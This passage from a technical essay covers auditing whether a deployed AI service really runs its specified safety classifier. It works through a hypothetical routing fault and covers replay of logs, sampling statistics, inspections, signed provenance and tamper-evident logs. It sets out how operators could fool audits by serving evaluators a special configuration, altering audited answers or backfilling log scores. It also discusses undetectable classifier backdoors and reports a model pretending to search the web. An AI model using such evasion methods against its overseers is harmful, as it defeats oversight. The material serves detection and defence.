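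A provider that prefers to alter individual answers may need to change very few of them. Proposition 1 in Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues' paper gives a minimum. Let d be the true difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, ε the largest difference that the auditor tolerates, and n_min the number of queries about the smaller group. The number of changed answers, m, must satisfy

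m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up to a whole number

Changing one answer shifts that group's rate by one divided by the group's size, so the difference between the two groups' rates shifts by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, each changed answer shifts the difference by 0.005, so a provider that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 has to change only two answers to meet it. If the smaller group accounts for only 40 of the 400 queries, the provider can meet the tolerance by changing one answer in that group.

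This formula applies only to differences between groups, but similar arithmetic works for a block rate. The invented service's evaluator flags it if ten or more of 100 probes pass. With the routing fault, 14 or 15 typically pass, so blocking five or six more would avoid the flag.

A provider can also answer every query honestly and change its model after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a provider that may do this as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's old queries. The provider's freedom depends on the model's capacity, roughly its ability to fit any pattern of answers. If a model can fit every pattern, its answers to the audited inputs place no restriction on its other answers. When the auditor has queried a share s₁ of one group and s₀ of the other, the differences between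 the groups that remain possible span a range of

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

The difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2. Querying a tenth of each group narrows that range only to 1.8. The formula depends on how many people the auditor queried in each group, not on which ones, so no way of choosing queries can beat random sampling.

The same researchers tried 500 settings of four types of model on three datasets, with audits that covered 10% of the data. The range left open to the provider grew with the model's capacity and came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the datasets. On the third, all the models had low capacity and the effect was weaker. The experiments used small classifiers for tabular data, not language models. Language models have much greater capacity, so an evaluator who repeats last year's probes and gets the same answers should not conclude much about other requests.

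Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, letting the holder of a secret key change the output by slightly altering the input. If digital signatures are secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. For certain simple models built on random features, they prove under other cryptographic assumptions that even an auditor with the complete model and its training data cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. A backdoored misuse classifier could therefore pass every feasible test of whether it behaves like the original. Comparing hashes would reveal that someone had replaced the specified file, but would not help if the specified file already contained the backdoor.

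### Comparing the audit interface with a second source

The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen's software by measuring emissions on the road rather than only in the laboratory. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues turn this approach into a statistical test. The auditor compares answers from the audit interface with those from a second source, such as the interface that ordinary users see, and counts the disagreements. The two sources may disagree a little even if the provider is honest, so the auditor first works out how many disagreements chance could produce.

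The researchers simulated a provider whose model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the men's rate, when the standard required 80%. On the audit interface, the provider changed 32% of women's unfavourable answers to favourable ones, which deceived an auditor who used that interface alone. A second auditor checked 127 of 750 queries against the user interface. This auditor had to guess each person's gender from their first name and was right 94.2% of the time. The researchers report a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation, but their published formula gives almost 100% for the same inputs, so the 70% is best treated as a rough figure.

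The evaluator of the invented service could send 100 harmful probes through the evaluators' connection and again from ordinary accounts. Suppose the two results would differ for 2% of the probes even without a fault, for instance because some requests score very close to the classifier's threshold. With the routing fault, they would differ for about 11%. If the evaluator flags the service when six or more probes give different results, the false-alarm rate is about 1.5% and the chance of detecting the fault is about 97%.

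The evaluator must measure the 2% independently. If the operator supplied the figure, it could claim 11%, and the evaluator would mistake the effect of the fault for ordinary variation. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove a general version of this point and compare it to the rule that financial auditors must be independent of the companies they audit.

Records donated by real users would be an even better second source, because those users did not know they were taking part in a test. But harmful requests to the invented service are so rare that 10,000 donated records would contain about one, so the evaluator still has to send harmful probes to test the classifier.

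### Ordinary accounts and random timing

An evaluator can obtain a second source by using accounts that look like any other customer's. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes "sock puppet audits", in which auditors use programs to impersonate a platform's users. The method works only if the provider cannot identify the accounts. This condition is harder to meet when testing safeguards than when testing loan applications, because an account that sends mostly harmful requests is conspicuous even if nobody knows who owns it. An operator that wants a credible result could agree in advance to let the evaluator use such accounts without disclosing which ones they are.

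Random timing protects against an operator that uses the specified configuration only when it expects an audit. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues observe that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, which gives the platforms time to prepare. If an operator ran the specified configuration for 30 days around an announced audit and a cheaper one for the rest of the year, a test on a random day would have a 92% chance of falling outside those 30 days. However, random timing doesn't help if the operator can recognise the evaluator's requests, because it can then treat them differently on any day.

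### Prior knowledge of plausible answers

An auditor who knows roughly what honest answers look like may notice altered ones. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues give the auditor a private set of examples with known correct answers. If a system makes more errors on them than a good model should, the auditor suspects manipulation. The examples have to stay private, because a provider that knows which answers the auditor considers plausible can choose answers that are both plausible and fair.

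The researchers tested the idea on photographs of celebrities and on census data about employment. To simulate manipulation, they applied four established methods of making models fairer, but only to the answers that the auditor would see. The simulated providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 reduced the amount a provider could hide to zero in only one of the four cases they illustrate. In that case, the task was to predict whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Good models make few errors on that task, so altered answers stand out more than they would on harder tasks, where ordinary errors are more common.

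A safeguard's test results can also be implausibly good. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests would block all of 100 probes only about 0.6% of the time, so a perfect score would suggest that the operator had replaced the classifier with a better one or was treating the probes specially. But if the operator runs the specified configuration only for evaluators, the results will match expectations, and evaluators can't detect the substitution by knowing what block rate to expect.

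### Queries that the provider cannot recognise

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's questions with cryptography. The auditor and provider first agree on a large set of candidate queries. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers through private information retrieval, a technique that prevents the provider from learning which ones. A provider that wants to cheat therefore has to spread its changes over the whole set instead of altering only the answers the auditor will check.

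The auditor also includes canaries, queries whose honest answers they already know. If the provider has changed m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k canaries exposes it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. In the earlier example with two changed answers out of 400, five unrecognised canaries would expose the manipulation only about 2.5% of the time.

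The researchers estimated the benefit of hidden queries by applying their formulas to three real datasets, assuming that the provider wants to hide half of its unfairness. The table gives results with 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden queries | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
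| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card clients, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection roughly doubles in the last two rows if, as the researchers assume, the provider wants at least an 80% chance of passing and therefore removes the whole difference between the groups from the candidate set. A less cautious provider could remove only half. In the reoffending data, it would change about 78 of 2,778 answers, the same proportion as 39 of 1,389 in the ordinary audit, so canaries would be no more likely to expose it. However, it would have only about an even chance of passing.

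Hidden queries also solve only part of the problem for safeguards. An operator could answer the whole candidate set with the specified configuration and run a different one for its users. It would not need to know which answers the auditor retrieved, because all of them would be correct. The auditor could detect this by taking the canaries' expected answers from the public service, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues suggest, but that again requires a second source that the operator doesn't recognise.

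### Is black-box access enough?

These results bear on a dispute about how much access auditors need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send requests and read responses. With only that access, they cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and they can easily miss rare failures and backdoors. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust its outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper therefore calls for auditors to see the model's internals, code, documentation and deployment details. Companies have argued against such access. Google, for example, lobbied the European Union on its AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.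 Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue mainly that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who examines only these cannot tell how the final system behaves, whereas black-box tests record the system's own responses. These tests also reveal fewer trade secrets, and auditors can reuse them when a developer changes its model. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest.

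However, Cen and Alur also claim that the results of black-box audits of AI systems are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, unlike audits of human recruiters, who could misreport their preferences. The manipulation results contradict this guarantee. An AI system's operator can direct auditors to different software, so Cen and Alur's argument holds only if the auditor's requests reach the system that users get.

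An auditor who examines a model's weights in a secure room may learn far more about that model than any customer could, but still has to establish that users' requests go to the same one. Of the additional kinds of access that Casper and colleagues recommend, code and deployment details are the most useful for checking a configuration match, because they can show how requests travel through the service. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that regulations should guarantee auditors access to the interfaces the public uses, as well as to the audit interfaces that providers control.

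## Replaying real requests through the specified configuration

In replay, an evaluator takes the operator's records of requests from real users, runs them through a copy of the specified configuration, and compares its decisions with those the deployed service made at the time. Because the evaluator sends no requests to the service, the operator can't give the evaluator special treatment. Replay is a form of counterfactual evaluation because it estimates what a configuration other than the deployed one would have done with the same requests.

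For each recorded request i, let dᵢ be 1 if the deployed service let it through and 0 if the service blocked it. Let sᵢ be the corresponding decision of the specified configuration. Over n requests, the difference between the two pass rates is

(1/n) Σ (dᵢ − sᵢ)

Replay sends the same n requests through both configurations, so a difference in their results can't be due to a change in the number of attempts. It can therefore distinguish a version of the hypothetical service that matches its specification and receives 100 harmful requests a day from a faulty version that receives 34.5, which incident counts could not do.

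| Service | Harmful requests per day | Passed in deployment | Would pass as specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| With the routing fault | 34.5 | 5 | 1.7 |

The share of incidents that people report doesn't affect the result either, because the comparison uses decisions instead of incidents. But the result still depends on what people asked. If users have stopped asking about explosives because they know the service blocks such questions, the log contains no evidence of how either configuration would handle them.

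OpenAI uses replay to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from earlier versions of ChatGPT, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. An evaluator of safeguards can do the same with the specified configuration instead of the new model.

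Real conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify evaluations, it flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A model is therefore less likely to recognize a replay as a test and behave more cautiously than it does with users.

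### From a log to a rate

The evaluator first draws a random sample of logged requests from every route and account type the specification covers. Williams and colleagues left out several kinds of traffic, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex and conversations with file attachments. That was acceptable for a forecast about ordinary ChatGPT use, but an evaluator who left out the API would miss any fault specific to it.

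Next, the evaluator rebuilds the specified configuration from saved copies of the model, classifier, system prompt and settings, and checks their hashes. This is possible only if the operator has kept these files. The evaluator then runs each sampled request through the rebuilt configuration, along with any earlier messages and account permissions that the safeguards would have used, and compares the decision with the logged one.

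Some differences will arise by chance, so the evaluator runs the specified configuration twice on the same requests to measure them. If the two runs disagree on 2% of harmful requests, a deployed service that matches the specification should disagree with each run about as often, while the routing fault would again raise the figure to about 11%. The evaluator should also compare pass rates, because some faults leave the disagreement rate unchanged. For example, if the specified filter blocks a certain request half the time, two of its runs will disagree on that request half the time. A run of the specified filter will also disagree half the time with a deployed filter that never blocks the request.

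A second run doesn't expose mistakes in the rebuild, because both runs contain them. Williams and colleagues had this problem when they forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the production system, and much less from changes in what users asked. An evaluator who compared only the rates might have wrongly reported that OpenAI had deployed a different model.

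The evaluator can guard against this by first replaying requests from a server whose configuration they have inspected. If the rebuild's decisions differ from that server's logged decisions more often than its own results differ between two runs, the rebuild is probably faulty.

The evaluator then sorts the remaining disagreements by cause. If the log includes the classifier's scores, they often narrow down the possibilities.

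| Log compared with replay | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The log has no score, but the replay produces one | The request bypassed the classifier |
| Both have scores, but the scores differ | A different classifier version or different input text |
| The scores agree, but the decisions differ | A different threshold or an exemption for the account |
| Two specified runs also disagree on this request | Chance |

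Finally, the evaluator reports the rate of unexplained disagreements for each route, with a confidence interval.

### How many records to check

The routing fault leaves 10% of requests without a score, whether or not they are harmful, so the evaluator can look for it in ordinary records. A random sample of 29 records has a 95% chance of including at least one unscored request, because 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. A sample of 300 would include about 30 on average, and finding exactly 30 would give a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14% for the share of requests left unscored.

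If all 300 records have a score, the 95% upper bound on the unscored share is about 1%. This rules out the 10% fault but not one that affects 0.8% of requests, which a sample of 300 would miss about 9% of the time. To show that the service stays within the agreed allowance of ten unscored requests in a million, the evaluator would need about 300,000 records, all with scores. This is feasible because a database query can count missing scores.

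Missing scores reveal only faults that leave requests unscored. To find out how many harmful requests got through because of any fault, the evaluator has to replay harmful requests, and only one request in 10,000 is harmful. The evaluator could replay a whole day's traffic, so that nobody has to decide which requests were harmful. Of the day's million requests, the specified classifier would block 95, and the deployed one blocked 85.5. But if the specification includes an expensive reasoning monitor, replaying every request could cost nearly as much as running that monitor for another day. It would also expose every user's messages to the audit.

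### Oversampling rare requests

A cheaper approach is to sample suspicious requests more heavily, then correct for it. If record i had a probability pᵢ of entering the sample, it stands for 1/pᵢ records in the log. Let hᵢ be 1 if the request is harmful, and let δᵢ be 1 if the specified configuration blocks it but the deployed one let it through. The estimated share of harmful requests that wrongly got through is

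Σ (hᵢδᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (hᵢ / pᵢ)

Pinterest uses a similar ratio to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. The company samples items with many views and high risk scores more often, then divides by the sampling probabilities to correct for this (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The risk score affects only an item's chance of being sampled, and a separate language model labels whether the item breaks the rules.

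Suppose the evaluator of the invented service runs a screening model that takes little compute over ten days of logs, which contain ten million requests. The model marks 100,000 as suspicious, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The evaluator then replays a random 20,000 of the suspicious requests, about 180 of which are harmful. A random sample of 20,000 from the whole log would contain about two harmful requests.

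If the specified configuration blocks 17 requests in this sample that the deployed service let through, the estimate for the suspicious group is 17 × 5 = 85 such requests over ten days, with a 95% interval of about 49 to 121. Among the 180 harmful requests, the rate is 9.4%, with an interval of 6% to 15%. If the classifier always gives the same score to the same text, none of these differences can be due to chance. If it is less consistent, chance differences would go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test relies on this and counts only the requests on which the two configurations disagree. Seventeen disagreements all in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 65,000 tries.

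The remaining 9.9 million requests are harder to assess. If the evaluator replays 10,000 of them and finds none that were wrongly passed, the group could still contain nearly 3,000 such requests over ten days, far more than the 85 in the suspicious group. The weights keep the estimate correct on average, but they provide no information about harmful requests that the screening model overlooks. OpenAI similarly considers replay better for common risks and targeted tests better for rare, severe ones.

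Labeling errors also matter more when harm is rare. If a reviewer wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, a full day's log would yield about 1,000 false cases alongside the 100 real ones. The sample of 20,000 suspicious requests would yield only about 20 false cases alongside its 180 real ones. Since both configurations let the false cases through, the rate observed in the sample would fall from 9.4% to 8.5%.

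Sampling only from requests that the deployed classifier has flagged would never reveal the fault, though the operator might suggest it as a simpler way to find harmful requests. The deployed classifier blocks 85.5 requests a day, and the specified classifier would block the same ones, so the evaluator would find perfect agreement even if 90% of traffic bypassed the classifier. The ten harmful requests a day that never reach the classifier have no chance of entering the sample, so weighting the sample cannot correct for their absence.

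Pinterest avoids this problem by giving unscored items a substitute score, such as the day's median, and adding a small constant to every item's risk score, so every item that anyone viewed has some chance of selection. The evaluator can also sample unscored requests more heavily, since the routing fault causes differences only in those requests.

### Swapping and removing components

Replay can also locate the cause of a difference. The evaluator starts with the specified configuration, replaces one component at a time with its deployed version, and replays the same requests. For the invented service, the results would be as follows.

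| Configuration replayed | Harmful requests that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Everything as specified | 5 |
| Deployed classifier, the rest as specified | 5 |
| Deployed threshold, the rest as specified | 5 |
| Deployed routing rules, the rest as specified | 14.5 |
| Everything as deployed | 14.5 |

The routing rules account for the whole difference. The results can be harder to interpret when there are two changes. Suppose the operator had also lowered the blocking threshold, so that the classifier stopped 99% of the harmful requests it received. The lower threshold alone would reduce the number that pass from 5 to 1, while the routing fault alone would raise it to 14.5. Together they give 10.9, because the lower threshold doesn't help with requests that never reach the classifier. An evaluator who saw only the overall rise of 5.9 would miss that one change alone raises the number by 9.5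 and the other alone lowers it by 4. The evaluator should therefore also work backwards from the deployed configuration, restoring one specified component at a time.

Switching a safeguard off in the copy shows how much it contributes. Suppose, as before, that the model refuses 80% of the harmful requests that get past the classifier.

| Classifier | Model refusals | Harmful requests answered, out of 100 |
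|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| Off | On | 20 |
| On | Off | 5 |
| Off | Off | 100 |

The classifier prevents 19 answers if the model also refuses requests and 95 if it doesn't, so a report should state which other safeguards were active. The evaluator can safely try different combinations of safeguards on the copy because no user receives its answers.

### Conversations and agents

A replay of a conversation is valid only up to the first point where the deployed and specified configurations make different decisions. Suppose the deployed service answered a harmful request that the specified configuration would have blocked, and the user then asked five follow-up questions about the answer. The user would not have asked those questions if the request had been blocked, so the evaluator should count one difference and ignore the later messages.

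A user whose request was blocked might have reworded it and tried again. If someone makes three attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.3%. With the routing fault, it is 37.5%. Replay measures only the rate per request, so it can't show how many times users would have tried. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, where few people try to get past a filter.

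The evaluator also has to replay everything that came before the request. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 cases in which earlier steps determine whether a business agent's final action is a violation. For example, sending a promotional email draft to an outside marketing platform is routine unless the draft contains internal pricing information. A checker that received only the final action detected 9% of the violations, while one that also reconstructed the earlier steps detected 96%. If the specified monitor reads the whole history, replaying only the last message could make a faithful service appear to differ from its specification.

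Agents also use tools, and the outside world may have changed since the original run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes live replay, which calls the real tools again, from mock replay, which gives the new configuration the recorded tool results. Live replay could send an email or delete a file a second time. Mock replay avoids this, but there is no recorded result to use once the agent takes a step the original run did not include.

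A simulator can fill some of these gaps. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool results for OpenAI's internal coding agents, giving it the original run, the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. This shows that one model could barely tell the runs apart, which is weaker evidence than showing that a safeguard would make the same decisions on simulated and real results.

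### CascadeLedger's paired replay

Replay can also reveal whether a decision depends on information it should not use. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for model cascades, which try a small model first and call a larger one only when necessary. A researcher testing a cascade needs to know that the router, the program that chooses the model, had no access to the correct answer when choosing, since that access would make the cascade look better than it is.

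The audit replays each routing decision as a pair of runs that differ in one hidden field, such as the correct answer. The configuration, the random seed and everything the router is allowed to read stay the same. The replay stops when the router is allowed to read the hidden field or when the runs diverge. If they diverge before the router is allowed to read the field, the router has used it.

Hu and colleagues tested the audit on faults they had planted. Checking the logs alone caught 99.83% of the faults that left a trace there, but none of the cases in which the router read hidden information without recording it. Adding paired replay caught 99.82% of those cases, with no false alarms on clean runs. In 784 of 2,304 comparisons with planted faults (34%), correcting the fault changed the conclusion about the cascade's quality and cost. These detection rates apply to the kinds of fault that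 the audit was designed to catch, and real faults may differ. The audit also relies on the software that records the runs to do so accurately.

CascadeLedger audits the choice of model, not safeguards, but an evaluator could adapt it to check whether a service treats evaluators differently. If the operator provides a working copy of its routing software, the evaluator can replay a request twice, changing only the label that identifies the account as an evaluator's. If the request takes a different route, the software uses that label. This test works only if the copy is the same software that serves users.

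### Learning from randomised decisions

Replay can determine what the specified configuration would have decided, but not what users would have done next. Van Emden and Kaptein (2018), in *contextual*, explain this difficulty using slot machines, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. If the operator assigned users to treatments at random, however, the behavior of those who got the specified treatment can indicate how the rest would have behaved under it.

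The standard method is inverse propensity weighting. Let xᵢ be a user's request, aᵢ the treatment the service chose and rᵢ the outcome. The propensity π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability with which the deployed service chose that treatment, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability with which the specified configuration would have chosen it. The estimated average outcome under the specified configuration is

(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

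Suppose the routing fault affects users at random and keeps each user on the same route. Of 100 users with harmful requests, 90 go through the classifier, and 13 of those eventually get an answer, some after several attempts. The specified configuration would have sent everyone through the classifier, so each of the 90 users has a weight of 1/0.9 and the other ten have a weight of zero. The estimated share of users who would get an answer under that configuration is 13 / 0.9 / 100, or about 14.4%. This estimate includes the effect of users rewording their requests, which replay alone would not capture.

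The method requires overlap, meaning that the deployed service must have had some chance of choosing every treatment that the specified configuration might choose:

π₀(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0

Most filters don't satisfy this condition because they always make the same decision about the same request. Suppose the specification sets the blocking threshold at 0.8, but the deployed service uses 0.9. Every request that scores 0.85 gets through, so the log has no examples of what users do after a block at that score. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes the same problem in advertising auctions, where the ad with the winning bid always appears, so nobody can observe how users would have responded to the others. According to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), training a system on such logs can fail catastrophically.

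An operator can ensure overlap by keeping the probability of every treatment above a minimum, as *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) suggests. But a very low minimum gives imprecise results. If only 1% of users get the specified treatment, an estimate from 10,000 users depends on about 100 of them, each counted a hundred times. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback* (2018) notes that the error can be large when the two policies are very different.

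For filters with a fixed threshold, *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) instead uses cases close to the boundary between two decisions. If the threshold is 0.9, an evaluator can compare what users do after requests that score 0.89 and 0.91, because those users are probably similar. The comparison gives little evidence about requests that score 0.99.

An operator could reasonably help an evaluator by choosing at random between two thresholds it considers safe, but it could not reasonably switch off a bioweapons filter at random. Propensity weighting will therefore seldom be available for the most important safeguards.

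### What a record must contain

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six preconditions for replaying an agent's decision under changed conditions. The table applies them to the invented service.

| Precondition | In the invented service |
|---|---|
| The exact model and version | The hash of version 4 of the classifier |
| The full context of the decision | The request and all earlier messages |
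| Control over randomness, or known limits on it | A random seed, or the disagreement between two specified runs |
| What the monitor saw | Whether the classifier read the whole conversation |
| The permissions and policy in force | The threshold of 0.8 and any account exemptions |
| A way to recreate the environment and the effects of tools | Nothing, because the classifier only reads text |

Solozobov scored four records of agent runs, three real and one synthetic, plus two versions of another synthetic record. None met the preconditions. However, the scoring software checks only some of the six preconditions and never gives full marks for the information about policy and replay, so no record could have passed. Solozobov also didn't attempt any replays, and so few records can't establish how often companies' logs are usable.

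All three real records included the model's name but not its exact version. An evaluator with such a record might rebuild the wrong configuration and mistake an ordinary update for a departure from the specified safeguards. Operators can easily avoid this by storing hashes of the model, classifier and settings with each request.

### Private logs from the audited party

Logs contain users' private conversations, which limits who can read them. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only aggregate results. An audit under the same rules may miss some of the most relevant requests, since people with harmful aims have a reason to opt out. An operator could instead run the replay on its own premises, under the evaluator's supervision, and release only the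 decisions and scores. The evaluator would then learn which decisions differed without reading most of the messages.

Researchers without access to private logs can use public conversations. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, through five of its models. For the three models that Williams and colleagues analysed, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. But WildChat has no record of what today's deployed safeguards decided, so an outsider checking for a match would also have to send the conversations to the deployed service.

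Even with complete access to the logs, the evaluator still depends on the operator that wrote them. To conceal the routing fault, an operator could delete the unscored records or add false scores. The evaluator can check for deletions by sending harmless requests from ordinary accounts and later looking for them in the log. If 10% of records are missing at random, 29 such requests again give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The evaluator can also compare the number of logged requests with an independent count, such as one taken from customers' bills.

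False scores are harder to detect. Replay would reveal a made-up score that differs from the specified classifier's, but an operator could run that classifier on the unscored requests afterwards and insert the correct scores. The log would then match the replay on every score, even though the classifier had not checked those requests before users got their answers. A harmful request with a blocking score and a delivered answer would still be suspicious, unless the operator had also changed the recorded decision. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes, would make this deception much harder.

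## Inspecting from inside and proving which safeguard ran

Replay depends on records the operator wrote. An evaluator with server access can check those records against the machines that produced them. Operators can also attach cryptographic evidence to individual responses, which users can check without waiting for an evaluator.

### Six steps of an inspection

Suppose the operator of the invented service runs 100 servers, and each gets 1% of the requests from every route. Engineers added ten of them in a hurry to cope with peak traffic, and these ten start up with old settings, so they never call the classifier. The table shows an inspection step by step.

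| Step | What the evaluator finds | Does it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| List every route that serves requests | The operator's diagram shows 90 servers, but the load balancer uses 100 | It gives a clue |
| Compare hashes with the frozen specification | The weights, system prompt, classifier and thresholds all match | No |
| Trace each artefact from build to release to running server | Ten servers hold the right classifier but don't call it | Yes, if the evaluator examines one of the ten |
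| Sample logs for evidence that each check ran | One delivered answer in ten has no score | Yes |
| Review overrides and exceptions | Nobody has approved any | No |
| Interview staff about practice | Managers describe the intended design, but an engineer may remember the old settings | Perhaps |

The accuracy of a list of routes depends on its sources. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advise auditors to take the inventory of models from the company's registry and cross-check it with training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. An evaluator can check routes in the same way, by comparing the operator's diagram with the load balancer's live settings and with customers' bills. This may reveal a reseller or an internal tool missing from the diagram.

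The hashes match because the ten servers hold the right files. The mistake is in their start-up settings. The agreed wording for the classifier doesn't mention these settings, so the evaluator should include them and the routing rules when freezing the specification. The evaluator should also compute the hashes on the servers that are answering users, not in the release archive.

An evaluator who traces the version 4 build forward will find a correct copy on every server. The evaluator can find the fault only by starting from a server and checking which programs handle a request before the answer is sent. A random sample of five servers has a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten affected servers, and a sample of 25 has a 95% chance.

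A sample of 29 log records also gives a 95% chance, but the records must come from the log of delivered answers. The classifier's own log contains only the 900,000 requests a day that it scored, so any sample from it would look perfect. Comparing the totals of the two logs would reveal the missing 100,000. The evaluator can then replay the sampled requests to check that the recorded scores are right.

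A review of overrides misses the invented fault because that fault was a mistake nobody approved. The review could have found the flag that disabled Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers for contractors, provided the evaluator read the flags on live accounts. A register of approved exceptions might not have listed that flag, because Anthropic had intended it for internal use.

Interviews are most useful for learning what happens when something breaks. If the classifier doesn't respond in time, the service may withhold the answer or send it without a score, and the specification may not cover this case. If the service sends the answer, a daily 15-minute outage would leave about 10,400 requests unscored, roughly a thousand times the agreed allowance.

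The Cloud Security Alliance covers many of these methods, including interviews, signed model files and ways of detecting unauthorised changes. For output filters, its guidelines call for checking whether controls exist, are documented and are tested by red-teamers. The invented service could pass all of these checks, because none of them counts how many answers went through the filter.

### Signed provenance and the release gate

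An inspection describes the servers on the day of the visit. To keep wrong components out between visits, an operator can check each one automatically before it goes into service. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that does this using signed provenance, a record of where a component came from and how it was made.

The record contains training claims, such as the data, code and software environment, and release claims, such as the file format, the results of security scans and the permissions the component needs. The producer signs these claims and ties them to the component's hash. This is safer than tying them to a name, because someone could attach the label "version 4" to another file.

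At the gate, software checks the file format, verifies the signatures and scans for malicious code. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the component and records why. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a format that allows hidden code to run when the file loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial run in an isolated environment then shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

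The operator of the hypothetical service could add a gate that lets a server start only if its settings call version 4 of the classifier. That would have stopped the ten servers, but a gate that checked only the classifier file would have let them through because the file was correct. The operator would also have to send every later settings change through the gate, or a flag changed on a running server would bypass it.

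Signatures identify who made a claim, but the claim can still be false. Tan and colleagues also accept that scans can't reliably find subtle backdoors in a model. Their position paper includes a plan for testing the gate, but no results yet on how many bad components it would stop or how many good ones it would delay.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter old entries without leaving a trace. One way to achieve this is to make each entry depend on the previous ones. Let H be a hash function, and let each record contain a request's hash, score, decision and time. For record i, the operator computes

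hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

and regularly sends the latest value to the evaluator. If the operator later changes, deletes or inserts a record, every value after it changes too, and the log no longer leads to the value that the evaluator holds.

This limits the deception described under replay, in which an operator adds correct scores to the log after users have their answers. If the operator has to send a value every minute, it has only a minute to do this. It would have to run the classifier on all traffic around the clock, so skipping the live check would save it almost nothing. Users would still lack protection, because a score that arrives after the answer can't block it.

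An operator could also keep two logs and show a different one to each evaluator. A transparency log prevents this by publishing the latest values so everyone can compare them. If the log arranges its hashes in a tree, a user can confirm that their request is among a million entries by checking about 20 hashes.

Even a perfect log contains only what the server wrote to it. In the invented service, it would keep 100,000 unscored records a day, which would help only if somebody looked at them. Such a log would also have been little use on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where logging of suspicious exchanges was off.

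### Attestation step by step

Attestation uses hardware to provide evidence of what is running, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the operator's claim. The operator runs the safeguard in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or change. The program in the enclave contains the classifier and the code that applies it.

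When f starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement m. When f answers request x with response r, it computes a commitment to both:

d = Hash(x, r)

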